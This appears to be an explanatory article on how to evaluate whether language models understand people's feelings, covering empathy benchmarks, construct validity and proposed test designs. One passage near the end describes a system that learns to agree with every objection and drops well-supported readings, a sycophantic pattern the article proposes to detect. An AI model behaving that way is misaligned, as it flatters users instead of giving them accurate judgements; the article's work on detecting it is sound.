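Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested, was also the judge. It judged each pair of replies in both orders, without being told which model had written them, and its seventh place in English doesn't suggest that it favoured its own replies. In a trial against three psychology experts, its overall agreement with them was reasonable (kappa 0.64). GPT-5's agreement was slightly higher (0.67), but Lv and colleagues chose Gemini partly because its judgements of which replies sounded natural were closer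 to the experts'.

The judge was instructed to favour replies that sounded like ordinary conversation and to penalise stock phrases, formal lists and excessive length. There is good reason to penalise length, since a systematic review by Sorin and colleagues, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), warned that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain. But a rule against long, structured replies may just replace one preference about style with another.

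Researchers could rewrite GPT-5's replies as short, plain conversation without changing their content, and have the judge compare them again. If the rewritten replies won, the original loss was mostly about style, but if they still lost, GPT-5 was probably failing to choose the right thing to say.

### Newer models in real conversations

Later models show a similar split on conversations with real people. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between chatbots and 11 Americans, who labelled their own emotions and the replies they preferred. The researchers then tested whether 11 models could predict those labels and preferences. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Mistral Large, Qwen 2.5 72B and MiMo v2 Pro.

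Lubrano and colleagues found that the models' rankings for recognising emotions, predicting preferences and writing replies were largely independent. Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, though it was right only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was the worst of the eleven models at answering yes-or-no questions about how the participant would have liked the chatbot to behave. Qwen was best at predicting how participants would rate the chatbot's emotional skills after a conversation. But its own replies scored nine points below those of the next-worst model, according to the project's website, AttuneBench.

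The study gives only weak evidence that emotion recognition is independent of the other skills. Ten of the eleven models had almost the same F1 for naming participants' emotions, between 0.13 and 0.14, so their order on that measure may be mostly chance, and a chance order is unlikely to match any other ranking. The study gives better evidence that a model can be good at one of the other skills without being good at the rest, because the models differed more on those. Even so, the evidence covers the preferences of only 11 people, and the only judge of the written replies was Mistral Large, which was also one of the models tested.

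### The same umbrella from two sides

Two people can also feel differently about the same event. In *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce one such difference. They wrote 24 stories about everyday help. In one, it starts pouring after class, and a student without an umbrella asks to share a classmate's. Half of the 48 Chinese students read the stories as the person receiving help and half as the person giving it. Both groups rated how grateful the recipient would feel, from 1 to 5.

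Recipients' ratings averaged 4.16 and givers' averaged 3.41, a difference of about 0.76. Recipients also rated helping as 0.54 points harder than givers did. Givers seem to play down both what they did and how much it meant to the other person.

The researchers gave the same stories to larger and smaller models from six companies: Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and its mini version, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Qwen3.7 Max and Flash, and Doubao 2.1 Pro and Turbo. People's gratitude ratings were 1.33 points higher when the student was in a hurry to get home than when she wasn't planning to leave anyway, and the models' were 1.16 to 1.83 points higher.

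The models responded much less to whether they were on the recipient's or the giver's side. The difference between the two ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.73 for Doubao 2.1 Pro, and for 11 of the 12 models it was clearly smaller than for people. Doubao 2.1 Pro matched people on gratitude, but all 12 models fell short of people on how hard it was to help.

Chen and colleagues told the models to answer as a Chinese university student, giving their own genuine impressions. This raised the difference by 0.10 on average, compared with an average shortfall of 0.44. Translating the stories into English also raised it for five of the six models from Chinese companies, but not to the students' level. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning helped earlier models in the college stories, so these models might do better with extended reasoning turned on.

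The students only imagined lending or borrowing an umbrella, and with 24 people on each side, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.09. It also isn't obvious that a model should reproduce this difference. If the classmate asks a chatbot whether the other student was grateful, a model that shares his underestimate will give him a worse answer. But if he feels unappreciated and wants to talk about it, the chatbot needs to know how things look to him, including what he has got wrong.

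## What evaluation could show instead

Showing that a system understands people's feelings poses much the same problem as showing that a questionnaire measures anxiety. In both cases, there is no direct measurement of the understanding or the anxiety to compare the score with. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is said to measure, and they have argued since the 1950s about how to establish it.

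In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support the claim that the test predicts sweaty palms. But if the test's author claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students presumably sweat over exams too.

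The author then has to find cases where anxiety and ambition predict different things. In the example, high scorers also seem tense to fellow fraternity members and think less efficiently after painful electric shocks. But the scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

A match with an emotion label is good evidence that a system can predict the label. Anyone who claims it also shows that the system understands how a person feels has to address the other explanations for the match.

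### Starting with the weakest step

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposes writing out every inference and assumption between the score and the conclusion, then collecting evidence on the most doubtful ones. Without such a plan, he warns, test makers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get, which can look good while leaving the doubtful assumptions untested.

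A high score on another set of observer labels is the easiest evidence to get in emotion recognition. It does not support the assumptions that the labels record feelings, that the categories are sound, that the average applies to one person, or that naming an emotion amounts to understanding it.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply the same ideas to software. They stress that construct validity is a matter of degree, and that agreement between two measures can be falsely reassuring if nobody has validated either. For example, some American courts use a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and it treats arrests as if they were crimes. It would probably agree with other programs that do the same, which would hide their shared mistake. Two emotion-recognition systems trained on onlookers' labels could also agree because they share a mistake.

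*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of one ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) but be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The test of emotional intensity that correlated at 0.97 with a general exam has a problem with discriminant validity.

Many benchmarks for language models come with little evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. Only 53% of the benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of those that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. Any definition of "understanding how someone feels" would be contested too, so an evaluator should say at the start which one they are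 using.

### Judging a true story

Research on empathic accuracy, which the psychologist William Ickes pioneered, deals with the first assumption by getting the answers from the person who had the feelings. A common version of the task, from Jamil Zaki and Kevin Ochsner, works like this:

1. A person tells a true story on camera. In the Dutch version that *Eyes on you* describes, one story is about a birthday with friends and another about a friend's death from a brain haemorrhage.
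2. Within half an hour, the storyteller watches the recording and turns a dial between 1 (extremely negative) and 9 (extremely positive) to show how they felt at each moment.
3. Other people watch the video and continuously rate how they think the storyteller felt.
4. The researchers average both sets of ratings over two-second periods and correlate them, as *Not As Good as You Think?* explains.

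The correlation measures how closely a judge's ratings rise and fall with the storyteller's, regardless of their level. Suppose a storyteller's ratings for five periods are 5, 4, 2, 2 and 4. A judge who answers 7, 6, 4, 4 and 6 rates every period two points too cheerful but gets a perfect correlation of 1. A judge who answers 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 is only 1.2 points off on average but gets a correlation of −0.27, having missed the moment when the story turned sad.

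In the Emotional Accuracy Test, storytellers rate ten emotions, including sadness, guilt, anger and worry, from 0 to 6, rather than using a single scale from bad to good. Judges estimate the same ten ratings. For each video, the researchers add up the differences and make the total negative, so 0 is perfect and −60 is the worst possible score.

### Transcripts against videos

In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told true stories about complex emotional experiences. A group of 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, where they could also see faces and hear tone of voice. The models judged the storytellers' emotions at least as accurately as the students did, for both positive and negative emotions.

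This is much better evidence than a match with observer labels. The storytellers were describing their own lives, so a model couldn't do well merely by reproducing strangers' impressions. Self-reports also contain errors, but they are at least about the feelings of the person being studied. The comparison was also fair to the human participants, some of whom had more information than the models.

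Someone who agrees to tell an emotional story on camera is unusually easy to read, because they explain what happened and often say how they felt about it. A transcript of Nadia, the nurse who said "fine" when a colleague asked about her promotion, would contain only that word.

A system's empathic accuracy also depends partly on whose stories the evaluator chooses. Earlier studies relied mainly on people without autism or a mental health condition, according to *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*. In *Do you feel me?*, participants judged sadness and happiness less accurately in autistic storytellers than in others. Average scores for happiness were 0.78 for autistic storytellers and 0.87 for the others. Accuracy did not differ significantly for anger or fear. A good result with expressive storytellers may not carry over to reserved ones.

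As with the emotional intelligence tests, the most important rival explanation is that the models predicted how most people would feel. Models are good at this. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, report close agreement between models' ratings and people's. The students could have relied on typical reactions too, so outscoring them doesn't rule this out.

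### Whether a good judge stays good

Anyone ranking judges first needs to know whether the scores are stable. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whom a computer model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

*Stable Across Time and Targets?* (Israelashvili, 2026) measured how stable human judges' scores are on the Emotional Accuracy Test. In one study, 27 people watched the same four videos twice, about 26 days apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.58. In the other, 62 students watched one set of videos and then a different set about 17 days later, and the correlation was 0.69. The samples were small, and the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.79. Still, people who do well with one set of storytellers clearly tend to do well with another.

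Some of that stability may come from how people use the scale. In the second study, people who gave high ratings the first time usually did so again, and adjusting for this habit lowered the correlation to 0.49. Israelashvili considers this figure a cautious estimate, because the adjustment may also remove some real accuracy.

A habit of giving low ratings could pass for insight. If a storyteller reports sadness of 5, disappointment of 4, worry of 2 and none of the other seven emotions, someone who answers 0 to everything would score −11. The participants in the first study averaged about −17 for their storytellers, or 1.7 points off per emotion. So rating everything low could beat an honest effort if most of the true ratings are low. An evaluator should therefore always report what a few thoughtless strategies would score.

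Testing a language model on videos of new storytellers would show more than retesting it on the same videos, where it may repeat its mistakes. Comparing the model's score with the average human score is also safer than saying it beat a certain share of people, because three or four videos give only a rough measure of one person's ability.

### Knowing the situation and knowing the person

Bean and colleagues advise testing separately any skill that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. Here, that skill is knowing how people usually feel in a given situation. A hypothetical study shows how to separate that skill from knowledge of the particular person.

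The researchers recruit 2,000 people, 100 for each of 20 situations, such as getting a promotion or failing a driving test. Each person talks about the event on camera and privately rates how they felt, from 0 (terrible) to 100 (wonderful). Suppose the averages for the 20 situations have a standard deviation of 20, and the ratings within each situation have a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation of all the ratings is then √(20² + 15²) = 25.

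The baseline gets one neutral sentence about each person, such as "a nurse has become a ward manager", and always answers with the average for that situation. It has never seen or heard any of these people, yet its answers correlate with their self-reports at 20/25 = 0.80, which many researchers would consider a very good result.

Two systems get the recordings as well. System A ignores differences between speakers and gives the situation's average with small random errors (standard deviation 5). System B detects how each person differs from the average, but makes larger random errors (standard deviation 20).

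| | Correlation across everyone | Correlation within a situation | Correlation across everyone after swapping recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | None | Not applicable |
| System A | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| System B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

For the middle column, the researchers compare each person only with others in the same situation, so knowing the situation no longer helps. For the last column, they give the system a recording of someone else in the same situation. System B does much worse with the wrong person's recording, but System A does just as well, which shows that System A wasn't using anything specific to the person in the right one.

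B's predictions contain a good deal of information about individuals, but they stray too far from each situation's average. The first column alone doesn't show this, because B does only as well as A there and neither does better than one sentence about the event. If B's predictions moved only 36% as far from each situation's average (15² / (15² + 20²) = 0.36), its correlation across everyone would rise to 0.88. Beating the baseline is therefore good evidence that a system has information about the person, but a system that loses to the baseline may have some too.

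The hard part is deciding what counts as the situation. "A nurse has become a ward manager" leaves out nearly everything about Nadia, while "A nurse who loves looking after patients has taken a desk job" reveals most of the answer. The baseline will do better the more the sentence includes, so researchers should write the sentences before they see any results and try both short and long versions.

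Researchers should also check whether people in the recordings say how they feel. If someone says "I was gutted", a system only has to translate that self-report into a label. Researchers could cut such remarks and report the results with and without them.

### Following one person for weeks

System B can tell people apart, but it might not detect if one of them became sadder next month. To test this, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

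*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports a study of this kind on symptoms of mental illness. Language models rated short diary entries, and their ratings correlated with people's own at 0.42 on average, which is about how well friends, relatives and clinicians agree with self-reports. The models' ratings tracked both day-to-day changes and overall levels. In every area, they also matched self-reports on the same symptoms better than self-reports on other symptoms. This last result is evidence of discriminant validity, because a model that only detected whether someone was having a bad day wouldn't produce it.

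The people in that study were describing their own lives, which made the models' task much easier. A study of emotions could use the same design with material in which people aren't talking about themselves, such as recordings of work meetings, if everyone recorded agreed to it.

Swapping can also test whether a system has learned about a particular person. Suppose a system learns from a month of Ana's recordings and mood ratings, then predicts her ratings for the following month. The researchers can have a system that learned from Ben's data make the same predictions. If it does equally well, the first system has learned about people in general and not about Ana. It would still be useful to a company with many customers, but its accuracy wouldn't justify a claim that it knows her.

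### Changing one fact

A system might track Ana's moods accurately without modelling what causes them, perhaps by detecting that she talks more slowly when she is sad. Evaluators can test whether it also models the causes by changing one fact about her situation and checking whether the system's judgement changes as it should.

If a description of Nadia adds that patients have exhausted her for years, a judgement that she is sad to leave them should change. If it adds that the hospital has repainted its car park, the judgement should stay the same. Both kinds of change are necessary because, as Bean and colleagues note, language models are sensitive to small variations in wording. Here are two invented systems, each with 100 changes of each kind:

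| | Revises after a relevant change | Revises after an irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|
| System C | 90 | 60 |
| System D | 75 | 5 |

System C responds to more of the relevant changes, but it revises its answers so readily that a revision is little evidence that it can distinguish the facts that matter from those that don't. System D's revisions are much better evidence of this. The evaluator would also have to check that each revision goes in the right direction.

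An evaluator can ask a real person, unlike an invented character, how her feelings would change if things were different, but she may be wrong. The best check is to wait until something does change. Suppose a hospital lets new managers keep two shifts a week with patients, starting on half of its wards, chosen at random. A system could predict which managers the shifts will cheer up, and researchers could compare the predictions with the managers' later ratings on both sets of wards. Nadia should gain a lot from the shifts, and a colleague who took the job to get away from patients should gain nothing.

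### Knowing when not to answer

Sometimes the evidence isn't enough to tell how someone feels, and a system that understood this would indicate the uncertainty. Researchers can have the system assign probabilities to its judgements and check whether these are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the judgements given a 70% probability turn out to be right.

Calibration alone doesn't show that a system can distinguish one person's feelings from another's. Suppose 70 out of 100 newly promoted people are pleased. A system that gives each of them a 70% chance of being pleased is perfectly calibrated, although it uses no information about them as individuals. A second system gives 50 of them a 90% chance and the other 50 a 50% chance. If 45 of the first group and 25 of the second are pleased, it is also perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are much more informative.

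The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.42 for the first system and 0.34 for the second, but accuracy doesn't distinguish them. If both systems have to name the likelier state, and the second says "pleased" when the chances are even, each names the correct state for 70 people.

The second system could also decline to answer when the chances are even. It would then be right for 90% of the people it judged and could suggest asking the others how they feel. Evaluators should report how often a system declines as well as how often it is right, because one that answers only when people are crying could be right every time and still be useless. They should also check who gets no answer. If a system mostly declines to judge people with reserved faces, its accuracy won't show how well it reads them.

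### Letting the person object

So far, the person has supplied the answers without knowing the system's conclusion. An evaluator could also tell Nadia that conclusion and let her object, as she did when her colleague's guess left out her worry about being a bad manager.

Nadia should write down how she feels before she sees the system's reading, because a confident reading might persuade her. The system should then get credit for using her correction, not for repeating it. A good test is whether it predicts her feelings about new events, such as her first budget meeting, more accurately after the correction.

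Some improvement might come from having more text. To check, the researchers could give the system another new manager's correction instead of Nadia's. If its predictions about Nadia are right 55% of the time without any correction, 58% with the other manager's and 70% with Nadia's, most of the improvement comes from what Nadia said about herself.

A system could also learn to agree with everything. To detect this, the researchers could ask some participants to object, without giving a reason, to a reading they had privately marked as correct. The system would be right to become less confident, since people usually know how they feel. But if it drops a well-supported reading as quickly as a poorly supported one, its revisions reflect a tendency to agree more than an understanding of the person.

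### Whether people feel understood

Many people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles want to feel understood, and researchers can ask them whether they feel that way. The feeling is worthwhile in itself, but it's weak evidence that the chatbot has understood them.

Models write replies that people like. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), raters judged replies to people seeking support on Reddit. Replies from three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. In *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of 300 support conversations, human judges preferred the model's reply in 47% of comparisons and the person's in 36%, and the rest were ties.

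Gueorguieva and colleagues then identified ten tactics in the replies, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings and giving advice. Models tended to paraphrase and validate first, perhaps also expressing sympathy, and then give advice and information. A longer version of this template matched 83–90% of the models' replies and 60–83% of those in a separate sample. People's replies were more varied.

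Following a formula doesn't rule out understanding. Doctors learn a routine for breaking bad news, and a good paraphrase has to get the facts right. But the models asked questions in only 1–11% of their replies in the first sample, and a reply without questions is a poor way to find out that Nadia is worried about being a bad manager. The high ratings could come largely from a style that suits almost anyone.

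It also matters who does the rating, because a rater who judges whether a reply would make someone feel understood is giving another observer label. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) found that experts agreed fairly well about how far a supporter had encouraged the other person to say more (a kappa of 0.69), but less well about how far the supporter had demonstrated understanding (0.43). Models came close to the experts' level of agreement overall, so they can do some of this rating. But in the HEART study, when people were divided and model judges disagreed with them, the models tended to favour warm replies that weren't specific to the conversation, which should score poorly on a test of understanding.

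Asking the person who received the reply solves this problem but introduces another, because the answer depends on who they think wrote it. In the preprint *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants rated replies as more empathic and supportive when the replies were attributed to a human than when they were attributed to AI. If they suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, they rated it lower. So the same words can make someone feel more or less understood, even though whatever understanding went into them is the same.

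People's empathy can also differ from how they express it. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 968 people practised comforting an AI that was playing someone in trouble. Their self-rated empathy was unrelated to how empathically they wrote. Of those who got personal feedback from an AI coach, 22% improved reliably, compared with 3% of those who got no feedback. They had probably learned how to show empathy, since three short conversations seem unlikely to have made them much better at understanding feelings.

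To separate understanding from style, researchers could give some people a reply written for them and others a reply written for someone else with the same kind of problem, after removing details that obviously don't fit. They would tell half of each group that a person wrote the reply and half that an AI did, then tell everyone the truth afterwards. If replies written for the recipient averaged 6.0 out of 7 for feeling understood and replies written for someone else averaged 5.8, nearly all of the feeling of being understood would come from wording that suits anyone with that kind of problem. If the replies written for someone else averaged 4.0, the details specific to each person would matter a great deal.

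### Matching the claim to the evidence

The evidence should match what the developer or buyer claims. A company that wants software to sort customers' calls by how angry they sound doesn't need to follow anyone for weeks, but an employer who wants to know how a particular worker feels would need far more evidence, even where such use was legal.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system predicts what onlookers will see | Agreement with observer labels on new recordings |
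| It estimates what people feel | Agreement with self-reports about real events, from reserved people as well as expressive ones |
| It knows more than the situation | Correlation with self-reports among people in the same situation, with lower accuracy when researchers swap the recordings |
| It follows one person's feelings | Agreement with that person's later self-reports, beating both their usual answer and a system that learned from someone else |
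| It knows what the feeling depends on | Revisions after relevant changes but not irrelevant ones, and correct predictions of what happens when something really changes |
| It knows how sure to be | Calibrated probabilities that differ between people in the same situation, and a record of when it declines to answer |
| It learns from the person | Better predictions about new events after that person's corrections than after someone else's |
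| It makes people feel understood | Ratings from the people it replied to, higher for their own replies than for borrowed ones, whoever they think the author is |
| It shares their feelings | None of these tests could show this |
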